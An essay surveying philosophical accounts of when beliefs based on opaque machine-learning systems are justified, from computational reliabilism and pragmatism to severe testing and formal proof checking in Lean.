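Durán's main example is a system he thinks nobody should believe. Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, trained four kinds of classifier to tell criminals from non-criminals, using photographs of 1,856 people. They said they had controlled for race, gender, age and facial expression, and concluded that their results showed that inferring criminality from faces is valid.

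One of the four, a type of neural network designed for images, had an AUC of 0.954. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen criminal than to a randomly chosen non-criminal from the test photographs. Durán reads the figure as being right about 95 per cent of the time, but the share of photographs the network labels correctly depends on where its users set the cut-off. Still, 0.954 is high, and the network had clearly found some difference between the two sets of photographs.

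Wu and Zhang then checked whether the network had just memorised its examples. They assigned the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" at random and trained it again. Accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about chance, and the rates of false positives and false negatives were both near 50 per cent. They also changed the network's architecture, retrained every layer and got the same high accuracy.

The random labels show that the original score depended on the real ones, but not why it did. According to *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020), the photographs of the 1,126 non-criminals came from the internet, while a police department supplied those of the 730 criminals. Any difference between the two sources, such as how the pictures were scanned or compressed, would match the labels perfectly. Random labels destroy that match too, so accuracy would have dropped to chance whether the network was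 responding to faces or to file quality. Wu and Zhang's control has the same weakness as OPERA's rerun, which used the same faulty cable.

Durán instead points out that researchers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing the data and settings, though he has no evidence that Wu and Zhang did so. He also notes that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets well but was wrong about how they move. His main objection is that the network's two categories have no connection to what criminologists, psychologists and lawyers know about crime. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which the system does not represent. Durán calls such systems "just a bunch of data analysis" and says that their scores, however high, do not justify belief.

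His conclusion is surely right, but the argument fits badly with reliabilism. Suppose the network kept separating convicted people from everyone else on new photographs, all taken with the same camera, in one country after another. It would then meet Durán's definition of reliability, because its outputs would be true most of the time, even without any basis in criminology. A reliabilist has a better reason to reject the network, which is that the photos came from two sources. This suggests that the score would collapse if a single photographer took all the pictures, in which case the network never had a propensity to produce mostly true outputs. The missing link to criminology is then a warning that something like this has probably gone wrong.

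### One terrible error

Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity started much of this debate, argued in a 2020 lecture that reliabilism is the wrong theory for neural networks. A face-recognition program might identify suspects correctly for years and then pick out an innocent person. That one mistake barely changes its success rate, but Humphreys thinks it can be bad enough for us to stop calling the program reliable. He calls such mistakes statistically insignificant but serious errors.

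*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked. About 37 seconds into Ariane 5's first flight, in 1996, the rocket broke up and destroyed itself. The software had tried to convert a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, and the number was above the format's maximum of 32,767. Despite the earlier successes, no engineer would have launched the same software again.

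Durán's defence depends on the cause of the error. Some errors are random, such as a calculation that goes wrong only once. He calls these epistemic bad luck and suggests running the program again under similar conditions. If a random fault affects one run in 10,000, it will affect both runs in only one of every 100 million independent pairs, so seeing the same serious error twice is strong evidence of a systematic fault.

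Durán thinks a systematic error means that something is wrong with the indicators. They may hold only under certain conditions. If people have tested a face-recognition program on uncovered faces and it fails on masked ones, Durán would suspend trust in it until the old conditions return or someone adapts it. An indicator may also be the wrong one, as accuracy was for Wu and Zhang's network, and then people must replace it once a better one is available. Or an indicator may be missing. NarxCare, an American system that rates patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a patient, Kathryn, because her pets' prescriptions were under her name and nobody had built in a check for this. For such cases, Durán relies on doctors and other experts to discuss the output and overrule the system if necessary.

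This defence works against the claim that one terrible error always cancels a good record, because any fallible method, including human judgement, will produce such an error if people use it for long enough. It is much weaker as protection against the errors themselves. A trained network with fixed weights and no random element normally gives the same answer to the same input, so the rerun test will class nearly all its errors as systematic. A reviewer also pointed out to Durán that nobody can sensibly rerun a rocket launch, and he replied by moving the Ariane case to the group with wrong indicators. His other remedies begin after someone has noticed the masks or the pets. Durán concedes that cross-checking every output would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm, so he reserves it for critical cases. He describes the result as a partial return to a human-centred theory.

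The defence does not answer Humphreys's further point that serious errors can undermine the belief that an agent "truly knows what they are talking about". One error can reveal how a system has been getting its right answers. If an image classifier labels a husky a wolf because there is snow behind it, we have reason to suspect that it recognised earlier wolves by the snow too. The success rate has hardly changed, but the record is now much weaker evidence that the classifier can recognise wolves on grass.

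### The user and the stakes

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, criticize computational reliabilism for not specifying how often a process must be right to count as reliable. They argue that this depends on how bad an error would be, and use a well-known pair of cases to illustrate it. On a Friday you see a long queue at the bank and decide to deposit your cheque on Saturday, because you remember that the bank opens then. If a late deposit means a small fine, it seems fair to say you know the bank will be open. If it means disaster, you don't seem to know until you have checked the opening hours, although your memory is just as good.

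A simple calculation shows how the threshold moves. Let p be the probability that an output is correct, B the benefit of acting on a correct output, and C the cost of acting on a wrong one, both compared with not acting. Acting pays on average when pB > (1 − p)C, which means

p > C/(B + C).

If a wrong output does as much harm as a right one does good, the output only has to be right more than half the time, but if the harm is 99 times the benefit, it has to be right more than 99 per cent of the time. This also answers much of Humphreys's worry, since a rare error can do enough harm to make reliance unreasonable even if the error rate stays the same.

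Some philosophers reject pragmatic encroachment, the idea that stakes affect knowledge. They say that you know equally well in both bank cases, but that acting on what you know is less wise in the second. The dispute hardly matters for someone deciding whether to rely on a system, because both sides would advise checking the opening hours in the second case.

Schmidt and Blatt's other criticism is that Durán and Formanek treat reliability as a property of the computer alone, when the reliability of a belief also depends on the person reading the screen. They work with KIARA, a project that develops robots to help emergency services with hazards such as dirty bombs. The robot's display might show "door, 100%". A novice may take this as beyond doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful, so the same output can lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable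 one in another. The robot's radiation map is a more dangerous case. The robot can detect radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory the source may not be solid, and a police officer who does not know this limit could trust the map where it is wrong.

Durán now accepts that the process includes more than the algorithm, though Schmidt and Blatt note that he hasn't worked out the consequences. Ferrario and Loi had already argued for treating the AI and its user as a pair. For instance, a patient whose doctor uses an AI system trusts the doctor, among other things, not to trust the system completely. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) builds this pairing into computational reliabilism by treating complementarity, where a person and a system together do better than either alone, as another reliability indicator.

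Most users cannot judge a system's reliability, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to test both the system and the training of the people who use it. A certifier would need to see the main design choices, the problems the developers expected and what they did about them. This requirement brings back some of the transparency that computational reliabilism was supposed to make unnecessary, though it demands far less than a full explanation of every output.

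### Reliable over which cases?

Durán also quotes Stefan Buijsman, who asks which cases a reliabilist should measure reliability over. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues tested an image classifier that labels more than 90 per cent of its test photographs correctly. They gave it pictures of ordinary vehicles turned to many angles, and it got about 97 per cent of the possible poses wrong, labelling an overturned school bus a snowplough and an overturned fire engine a bobsled. The classifier is very good on ordinary photographs of upright vehicles but very unreliable across all the pictures it could receive.

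We can make any process that is sometimes right count as reliable by describing it narrowly enough. Someone who adds two positive whole numbers when she should multiply them gets the right answer only for 2 × 2, but her method is perfect if we count only that case. The same concern applies to the reply that the process is "believing the classifier about upright vehicles", and that this process is reliable. So we need to choose the range of cases without looking at which answers were right.

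Buijsman suggests counting cases that resemble the one at hand, both in the input and in what the person comes to believe. This helps with programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. When Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three of them in 2018, accuracy was around 99 per cent for light-skinned men but as low as 65 per cent for dark-skinned women. An average over all faces would mislead both groups. Under Buijsman's rule, each person would instead look at the results for faces like their own.

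The rule does not specify how close the resemblance must be. A forecaster could judge the DeepMind model's track for Isaias by its record on all storms, on Atlantic storms or on storms in the Gulf at that time of year, and each narrower class contains fewer storms. Durán says that some systems are only locally reliable, and he suspects that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was one of them. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' judgement. But journalists have reported that IBM exaggerated what Watson could do, so it may not have been very reliable in the United States either. To judge whether a system is reliable for her case, a user needs to know what it was tested on, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

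### Being right by luck

A system might also be right for a bad reason. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a hospital that trains a model to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The X-rays of healthy and infected patients come from different collections, which differ in how much space appears above the shoulders, and the model partly learns to rely on that space. The face classifier had the same problem, but Vandenburgh asks us to suppose that this model still does well in practice.

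Vandenburgh compares the X-ray model's user to someone who looks at a stopped clock showing 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14. Her belief is true, and it is justified because clocks are usually right, but she does not know the time. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. The X-ray model may be worse than the clock, because the way it works depends on luck. Vandenburgh therefore also compares it to a court case about a bus crash in which the only evidence against the Blue Bus company is that it runs 80 per cent of the city's buses. The company is probably to blame, but it would be wrong to hold it liable on that basis. Similarly, if 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a model that calls everyone healthy is right 98 per cent of the time without using any information about them.

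Vandenburgh concludes that a model is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. He explains knowledge partly through safety, which requires that a belief could not easily have been false. The X-ray model fails this test if a slightly different position on the table would have changed its answer.

A reliabilist who treats reliability as a propensity can accept much of this. If a small change in how staff position patients would ruin the model's accuracy, its propensity to be right over a sensible range of cases is poor, whatever its record. The model that calls everyone healthy is harder for this view to handle, because its 98 per cent accuracy is a genuine propensity as long as the disease stays rare. The best reply is to count its results for sick patients separately, since it is always wrong about them.

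Knowledge also seems too strict a requirement in many cases. Before Isaias arrived, nobody knew that it would come ashore in the western Panhandle, but forecasters could have had good reason to warn people there. Vandenburgh's standard is more convincing when someone wants to stop investigating, as a court does when it reaches a verdict.

### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Scientists rely on many things they cannot check, including thermometers and other scientists. Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that the reasons for trusting these do not apply to deep learning, although he believes scientists can be justified in trusting it.

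He first argues that a track record is not a sufficient reason for trust. Developers usually test a network on cases drawn at random from the same pool as its training data. Networks that do equally well on this test can behave very differently in use. In many fields, extreme events are also much more common than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test set can leave out cases that matter.

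Some instruments work by a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a radioactive particle knocks electrons loose from a gas, and these knock loose more until the device can detect the charge. People can trust these instruments without understanding them. Seventeenth-century astronomers did not know how their lenses magnified, but the glass bent light the same way every time, and they could find out by trial where it worked. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, follow a procedure designed from theory, and we trust them because we know the principles and when they apply. Duede argues that a neural network is neither kind of instrument, because no direct physical connection to the world fixes its output and, although anyone can write down its arithmetic, nobody knows which principles, if any, the arithmetic carries out.

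The contrast with lenses is less sharp than Duede makes it. A network with fixed weights is as constant as a lens, and people can also test it by trial. The important difference is that testing a network gives less evidence about the cases between those tested. Mercury expands smoothly, so someone who has checked a thermometer at 10 and 20 degrees can be fairly confident about 15. But a classifier that recognises a school bus from two angles may still misclassify it from an angle between them. When Durán compares his indicators to the reasons for trusting a microscope, he includes the laws of optics among those reasons, and there are no comparable laws for a neural network.

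Trust in experts works differently. A physicist who cannot follow a proof may still believe the theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and other mathematicians reviewed the proof. Her trust makes sense because the proof exists and somebody can check it. Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, as Duede is willing to suppose, nobody can examine them, so trust in the network can't be traced back to a person who has seen the evidence. Methods that estimate which parts of an input affected an output don't solve this problem. They only show how the output would change if the input did, and we don't learn an expert's reasons by guessing how she would have answered a different question.

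Duede concludes that deep learning needs a new kind of justification. He expects it to come partly from researchers who study the models themselves through observation and experiment, though he thought the methods available in 2022 were not yet robust enough.

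## Pragmatism: trusting what works and stays open to correction

Duede looks for a new kind of justification for deep learning. Pragmatists would begin by justifying it as they justify every method, from arithmetic to medicine, by its success in use and a readiness to correct mistakes. They think no method comes with a guarantee, so they do not see the lack of one as a special defect of neural networks.

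### Doubt and belief

Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, knew about systematic error from his work measuring gravity for the United States Coast Survey. In the 1870s he showed that the stands holding European surveyors' pendulums swayed slightly, which had biased their results. Peirce's *The Fixation of Belief* (1877) treats a belief as a habit that guides action. Someone who believes a bridge is safe, for example, will drive over it when she needs to. In a manuscript, Peirce adds that confidence shows in what people will pay. He would pay less for an insurance policy if he thought the company might fail than if he were sure it would honour its policies.

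Some of this sounds like Goldman's reliabilism, which came a century later. Peirce calls a habit of inference good if it generally leads from true premises to true conclusions. For example, if we see a spinning copper disk stop quickly between the poles of a magnet and infer that every copper disk will do the same, we are following a habit of treating one piece of copper like another. Peirce adds that the same habit would be much less safe with brass.

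Peirce describes doubt as an uneasy state that people struggle to escape. He calls this struggle inquiry, and it ends when the doubt does. He argues that a proof only needs to start from statements nobody in fact doubts, rather than from statements nobody could possibly doubt, as many philosophers had held. Putting a question mark after a sentence, he says, does not create a real doubt. By this standard, forecasters would have reason to abandon a hurricane model after a run of inaccurate track forecasts, but not merely because it could be wrong.

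But people can be free of doubt because they have never checked their beliefs. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Peirce calls keeping a belief this way the method of tenacity. People can also let an authority decide for them, or believe whatever seems agreeable to reason. Peirce thinks all these methods eventually break down, because people meet others who believe something else and start to wonder whether their own opinion was an accident. Science does better because it lets beliefs depend on something "upon which our thinking has no effect". A hospital that never compares its diagnostic system's results with biopsies may feel no doubt about the system, but it is relying on tenacity or the vendor's authority.

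In *Lessons from Pragmatism for Philosophers of Science*, Stump describes the attitude behind this as fallibilism. Any belief could be wrong and is therefore open to inquiry, but people cannot question everything at once because they have to start from something. A fallibilist can still claim to know things. Stump also suggests that people should inquire most when they are complacent, whereas Peirce waits for a real doubt. Stump's version is safer for opaque systems because their errors often look exactly like their correct answers and so raise no doubt.

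### Dewey's warranted assertions

In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), John Dewey blamed the demand for guarantees on Greek philosophers, who had ranked knowledge of unchanging things above practical skill because action always involves risk. Dewey thought knowing involves risk too, since experimenters learn by changing something and watching what follows.

Dewey's *Logic* (1938) describes inquiry as turning an unsettled situation into a settled one. When a fire breaks out in a crowded hall, people do not know whether they will get out, but some facts are fixed, such as where the fire and the exits are. They use those facts to form a plan, and acting on the plan tests it. Dewey called the result of a well-conducted inquiry a warranted assertion. He preferred this term to "knowledge" because it refers to the inquiry that supplied the warrant and allows for later inquiry to withdraw it.

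Bertrand Russell objected that Dewey had made truth depend on whether people were satisfied with the consequences. Dewey answered that the conditions of the problem have to be satisfied, whatever the person feels. If a chatbot helps someone prepare a tax return that delights her but that the tax office will reject, Dewey would say that her problem is still unsolved.

### Reichenbach's argument for induction

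Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, agreed with Hume that nobody can show that induction will work. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he argued that we should use it anyway. He compared us to a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could.

Suppose a system has been right in m of its first n cases, and write fₙ = m/n. Reichenbach's rule is to assume that the long-run share of right answers is close to fₙ, and to revise this figure as n grows. The argument runs:

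1. The aim of induction is to find p, the value at which this share settles in the long run.
2. Either there is such a value or there is not.
3. If there is, then for any margin δ, however small, there is a number N such that fₙ stays within δ of p for every n greater than N. So someone who keeps applying the rule will get as close to p as she likes and stay there.
4. If there is no such value, no method can find it.
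5. Therefore, if any method can succeed, Reichenbach's rule will.

The third premise is the definition of a limit, so the argument does not depend on the assumption that nature is uniform. Reichenbach also considered a clairvoyant who predicts the future without using induction. If she predicts well, her record will show it, and anyone can apply the rule to it. Much the same is true of an opaque neural network.

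Other rules pass the same test. One adds 1,000 imaginary successes to every record and estimates the long-run share as (m + 1,000)/(n + 1,000). If a system gets its first ten cases wrong, Reichenbach's rule gives a success rate of zero and the rival gives 99 per cent. If the system fails a million times in a row, the rival's estimate drops to 0.1 per cent. The imaginary successes matter less as the record grows, so this rule also finds p whenever p exists. There are infinitely many such rules, and for any record so far, some of them give whatever estimate you want. Reichenbach knew this and preferred his own rule because it was simpler, but its simplicity does not show that it gets close to p any sooner. Wesley Salmon and others looked for further conditions that would eliminate the rivals, but they did not reach general agreement.

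The argument also doesn't establish how large N is. A forecaster with a storm three days away needs to know whether two seasons are enough, but Reichenbach can only tell her to keep counting. His argument is a good reason to keep a record and revise it, but gives little support to any particular estimate.

### Severe tests

Peirce made a similar claim, that induction corrects itself if people persist with it. Larry Laudan thought this reduced a broad claim about science to a narrow one about sampling, and called his chapter on it *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis* (Laudan, 1981). Mayo (2005), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, defends a more ambitious reading, on which induction is the experimental testing of a theory and science grows because its methods find errors. In the paper's second half, posted online as *(Part 2) Peircean Induction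 and the Error-Correcting Thesis* (2013), Mayo argues that Peirce meant more than that estimates improve as the sample grows. That improvement depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. At OPERA, for instance, measuring more neutrinos would not have exposed the loose cable.

In Deborah Mayo's account, a claim has passed a severe test if the results agree with it and would very probably have agreed less well if the claim were false. One of her examples is a study of whether hormone replacement therapy improves memory. The claim that it does passed with a severity of only about 0.36, meaning that if the therapy did nothing, the study had only about a 36 per cent chance of a less favourable result.

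The same reasoning applies to a diagnostic system that always misses tumours near the collarbone. If one scan in a hundred shows such a tumour, a test on 50 random scans has about a 39 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of including at least one, while a test on 500 has a chance of more than 99 per cent. If the hospital left such scans out of its test collection, the chance is zero however many scans it uses, and a perfect score is no evidence that the system lacks this fault.

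The philosopher David Watson combines pragmatism with Mayo's approach in his work on machine learning. He wants people to judge each system in the setting where they use it, and he rejects both opposition to automation on principle and the belief that better algorithms will solve society's problems.

### Wittgenstein, Turing and the falling bridge

Alan Turing attended Ludwig Wittgenstein's 1939 Cambridge lectures on the foundations of mathematics and argued with him. One of their disputes was over whether a contradiction in a system of calculation does any harm. Wittgenstein discussed the liar paradox, in which a man says "I am lying". If he is lying, then he is not lying, and if he is not lying, then he is. Wittgenstein responded, "Well, so what?" He thought that the sentence has no use and that people can decline to draw conclusions from it.

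Turing objected that this is harder than it sounds. Suppose a calculus yields both "12 × 12 = 144" and its denial. From the first we can infer "12 × 12 = 144 or this beam will hold", because an "or" statement is true if either part is. The denial then rules out the first part, which leaves "this beam will hold". Each step looks harmless, so banning only the rule that anything follows from a contradiction will not stop people from deriving any statement they like. Matthíasson (2020), in *Contradictions and falling bridges*, notes that the standard reply today is to adopt a paraconsistent logic, which restricts the rules of inference so that a contradiction no longer implies every statement.

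Turing's other, practical worry was that an engineer might give his clerks a system of calculation with a hidden contradiction, and that nobody would find it until a bridge they had designed with the system fell down. Wittgenstein told him that "if a contradiction may lead you into trouble, so may anything." He said that a bridge falls because somebody used a wrong natural law, such as a wrong coefficient, or multiplied wrongly, and he denied that "the calculus is wrong" was a third possibility.

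The philosopher Charles Chihara sided with Turing, arguing that even if the engineers followed their rules perfectly and had correct data, the bridge could still fall because the rules were unsound. On Matthíasson's reading, Wittgenstein can answer that if the engineers' rules forbid conclusions from a contradiction, anyone who draws such a conclusion has miscalculated, and a careful recheck will find the mistake. He can add that if the calculus instead yields a false statement about forces, such as F ≠ ma, the falsehood causes the trouble and would be just as bad in a consistent calculus.

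This works for engineers who adopted a paraconsistent logic at the start. Turing had in mind people using Frege's system, which allows any conclusion to be derived from a contradiction, so every step they took would pass a recheck. We can still say that their calculus misdescribed the bridge, but this does not help them find the fault, because each physical law they used might pass its own test. They would more likely find it when a calculation disagreed with a test on a real beam or with a second calculation done a different way.

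Wittgenstein was nevertheless right that a useful calculus does not become useless because it contains a contradiction. For more than a century, mathematicians found the slope of the curve y = x² by dividing (x + h)² − x² by h to get 2x + h, and then dropping the h. They treated h as nonzero when they divided and as zero when they dropped it. George Berkeley pointed out this contradiction in 1734, but people kept using the method because its results agreed with observation and they knew which steps to avoid. Consistency also does not guarantee success. A consistency proof would not have saved the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in 1940 because its designers had not allowed for the way wind can make a flexible deck twist.

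Engineers can therefore reasonably use mathematics that nobody has proved consistent from secure assumptions, as long as they test the results. People who rely on a neural network are often worse off than Berkeley's contemporaries, because they do not know which inputs to avoid.

### Relying on AI

In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) asks what people expect when they rely on an AI system, rather than what must be added to reliance to make it trust. He illustrates the answer with Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for Covid-19 in X-rays. Bob's reliance is appropriate if he follows the system when it is right and his own judgement when it is wrong. It is efficient if he does not waste effort, but Bob studies the documentation, interrupts colleagues for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface, while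 other doctors get equally good results with much less work. His reliance is calibrated if he relies on the system because of what it can actually do.

Ferrario then defines trust as a property that all reliance has to some degree. It rises as the user monitors the system less, and as she becomes more confident of benefiting from it. This definition makes trust easier to measure but creates a difficulty for a pragmatist. Bob usually cannot tell at the time whether a diagnosis is right, because if he could, he would not need the system. If the system's good record leads him to stop checking it, he will have no way to notice if it starts making more mistakes.

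Suppose Bob checks one diagnosis in 20, chosen at random, and his checks catch every error in the diagnoses he examines. On average, 19 wrong diagnoses will get past him before he catches the first. Ferrario accepts that a system's quality may degrade and that a hospital may require checks even from confident doctors. For a pragmatist, those checks are essential. Bob can reasonably check less as the evidence builds up, but he should not stop. How often he should check depends on what those 19 errors would do to the patients.

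### Justifying the use of a system

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, defend a related view, though they do not present it as pragmatism. They argue that people can trust a system they don't understand if it is reliable and its use is justifiable, meaning that there is an acceptable ethical case for how its expected benefits and harms fall on different people. Justifiability in this sense is separate from whether a belief is reasonable.

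Motivating reasons move someone to act, while normative reasons count in favour of the act. For example, John gives blood because he wants the blood service to test him for a disease he may have. His reason explains the act but does not justify it, since he could have seen his doctor without putting anyone at risk. Similarly, an appeal judge examines the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion and usually ignores what else may have influenced the decision.

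Babic and colleagues think that common tools for explaining AI outputs are supposed to provide motivating reasons but don't. One such tool, LIME, takes a single decision, such as refusing Steve a loan, and builds a simple model that gives the same answer for cases like his. Steve may learn that a higher income would have helped, but the simple model only approximates the original system near his case and does not show how that system works. A patient placed low in the queue for a kidney needs good reasons for ordering the queue that way, rather than an account of how the system produced the order.

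Their example of trust without understanding is paracetamol. Scientists still do not fully know how it relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee medicines. A pragmatist would add that doctors watched what happened to people who took it, and so learned that an overdose can destroy the liver.

The kidney case shows the limits of an ethical justification. Everyone could agree that the queue should favour patients who are likely to survive the operation without knowing whether the system predicts survival correctly. Babic and colleagues also require reliability, but say little about how to establish it. They do want people to revisit a justification after seeing its results. For example, if a rule to treat the sickest patients first leads a hospital to turn away far more Black patients than white ones, the hospital should check whether its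 measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients.

### Where pragmatism and reliabilism part

Two hypothetical hospitals use the same diagnostic system on similar patients, and each reports a year without a known error. The first checks every diagnosis against what later happened to the patient, while the second waits for complaints. If the system is reliable, a strict reliabilist will say that the doctors in both hospitals have justified beliefs. A pragmatist will say that success counts as evidence only where people would notice failures and respond to them, so only the first hospital has much evidence. The second could have had the same record with a bad system.

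Durán could accept most of this, since his social indicators include scrutiny by other experts. He would treat the follow-up as a sign of reliability, which is still a property of the system and how people use it. For a pragmatist, the follow-up is also part of what makes continued reliance reasonable. The difference matters if, for example, both hospitals buy a new scanner and the system starts making mistakes. The first hospital has a good chance of finding out, and its doctors had that protection even before the scanner changed.

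### False theories that worked

Ptolemy's astronomy is an awkward case for anyone who trusts what works. In his second-century system, each planet moves on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre travels around a larger circle centred near the Earth. Astronomers used versions of it to predict the positions of planets for about 1,400 years. In another paper from 1981, Laudan listed many other successful theories that scientists now reject, including the theory that heat is a fluid.

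The pragmatist first replies that the success was real but narrow. Ptolemy's epicycles for the outer planets work because they reproduce the effect of the Earth's yearly motion around the Sun. People who relied on his tables to find Mars were mostly justified. They had much less reason to believe that Mars really moves on an epicycle, because enough circles can reproduce almost any path. Good predictions of position were therefore not what Mayo calls a severe test of whether the circles existed.

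Even so, the practice may not have noticed a failure, or may have been slow to correct it. Ptolemy's theory implied that the Moon should sometimes look nearly twice as wide as at other times, which anyone could see was false. Astronomers kept the theory because it predicted the Moon's position well, and about 1,200 years passed before Ibn al-Shatir, in Damascus, produced one without this fault. Stump argues that nature can surprise people whatever they assume, and that scientific disputes do get resolved. He cites a dispute in particle physics that ended when one side admitted it could no longer explain the results away, but the case of the Moon shows that correction can take many centuries.

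Correction came faster when astronomers had better data and took small errors seriously. Johannes Kepler's theory of Mars differed from Tycho Brahe's observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. He trusted the observations, gave up the theory and eventually arrived at an ellipse. Peirce thought Kepler's greatest service was persuading astronomers to stop comparing systems of epicycles and find the actual shape of the orbit.

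Bloodletting fits the pragmatist's account better. Doctors believed for about two thousand years that it worked, because they bled patients and many recovered. Most of those patients would have recovered anyway, so doctors would have seen much the same results even if bleeding were useless. In 1835 the French physician Pierre Louis published a comparison of 77 pneumonia patients. Of those bled in the first four days of the illness, 44 per cent died, compared with 25 per cent of those bled later. His groups were small and he had not assigned patients to them randomly, but his method could have shown that early bleeding did not help.

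## Verification: checking the output instead of trusting the system

Pierre Louis had to compare 77 patients because he couldn't tell from a single recovery whether bleeding had helped. Some results are much easier to judge. Suppose a program returns 89 and 97 as the factors of 8,633. Finding them by dividing by each prime in turn would take 24 attempts, but checking them takes one multiplication. The check doesn't depend on how the program works, how often it has been right before or whether its programmer is honest.

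With bigger numbers, finding the factors takes far more work than checking them. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed an audience that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. He reportedly said that finding the two factors had taken him three years of Sundays.

The verification-based view starts from cases like these. If people can check an output without relying on its source, they do not have to trust the source. A factoring program that is wrong 999 times in 1,000 would still be worth running, because its user can reject the wrong answers in seconds. She would need its track record only to estimate how long she will wait for a correct one.

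A reliabilist can agree with this, because the process that produces the user's belief now includes the multiplication, and multiplication is reliable. She still relies on the multiplication, but it is simpler and better tested than the program, and anyone can repeat it. However, multiplication can only check proposed factors. If the program had said that 8,633 is prime, she would have had nothing to multiply and would have needed another method.

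### Discovery and justification

Duede, who doubts that a track record is enough to justify trust in a neural network, thinks scientists can often do without that trust. He uses Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery, where people look for hypotheses worth pursuing, and the context of justification, where they establish whether a hypothesis is right. In the context of discovery, an opaque network only has to suggest where to look. Its opacity becomes a problem when scientists treat its output as the finding.

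One of Duede's examples comes from the study of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot with some numbers from geometry and others from algebra, and in 2021 a team that included DeepMind researchers suspected a connection between them. The team trained a network to predict an algebraic number, called the signature, from a knot's geometric measurements. The network was right about 78 per cent of the time, which suggested a connection. The team then measured which inputs affected the predictions most, narrowed them to three, and guessed a formula. The guess failed for some knots built to test it, so the team revised it and proved the new version. A mathematician who distrusts neural networks can read the proof and ignore the network, because no step depends on it.

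Even when people check a network's output, its reliability matters a little, because bad hints waste their time. Somebody also has to be able to justify the output. When the DeepMind model predicted the track of Isaias, the prediction was itself the finding, and nobody could prove it before the storm arrived.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Mathematicians can now leave much of the work of justifying a theorem to a computer. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its users have built Mathlib, a library with nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

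Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, use a small example. For any two real numbers a and b that are not negative,

√(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2.

On paper the proof takes one line. A square is never negative, so (√a − √b)² = a − 2√(ab) + b ≥ 0, and rearranging this gives the result. In Lean the work goes as follows:

1. Somebody writes the statement in Lean's language, including the conditions that a and b are real and not negative.
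2. A person or an AI system writes the proof. It can be quite short, because it may tell Lean to use a built-in procedure for a routine step such as the rearranging.
3. Lean expands these instructions into a complete proof with every logical step written out.
4. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, goes through the complete proof. It accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules and the proof ends in exactly the statement from step 1.
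5. Lean lists the axioms behind the proof. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" where a proof should be, and the gap shows up in this list.

Nonsense that an AI system writes in step 2 will fail in step 4, however confident or well written it is. But we still have to trust three things. The first is the kernel, along with the computer it runs on.

Trusting a Lean proof also means trusting its axioms. Most proofs in Lean use the same three, one of which is a form of the axiom of choice. Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translates set theory into a logic like Lean's, and a version of that logic back into set theory with some added axioms about very large infinite sets. Someone who accepts the usual reasons for trusting standard set theory (ZFC) therefore has little extra to worry about.

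Finally, the formal statement has to mean what people think it means. Mickus and Petkevičius show a version of the inequality that requires a and b to be at least 1. This version doesn't cover a = ½, but the kernel would still accept a proof of it because the kernel can't check whether the statement matches what the author intended.

### Are unchecked proofs usable?

Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, argues that AI mathematics needs this kind of check however good the AI becomes. He first considers a system that gets each step of an argument right 99 per cent of the time. If the argument has 1,000 steps and the errors are independent, the chance that all of it is right is

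0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 0.004 per cent. He expects systems to improve, so he then imagines one that writes 100 research papers a day, of which 99 are perfect. He still would not rely on it. To find the bad paper he would have to read all 100, and checking a paper at the edge of research may not be much easier than writing one. Going from 99 per cent to 99.999 would not help, because in his view any error rate above zero makes the tool unusable for mathematics. He would much rather have ten papers a year with formal proofs.

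The first calculation assumes that errors go uncorrected, so it would apply equally to human mathematicians who never reread their work. If a proof assistant's kernel rejects each wrong step at once and the system tries again, one that is right 99 per cent of the time needs on average only about 1,010 attempts to complete 1,000 steps.

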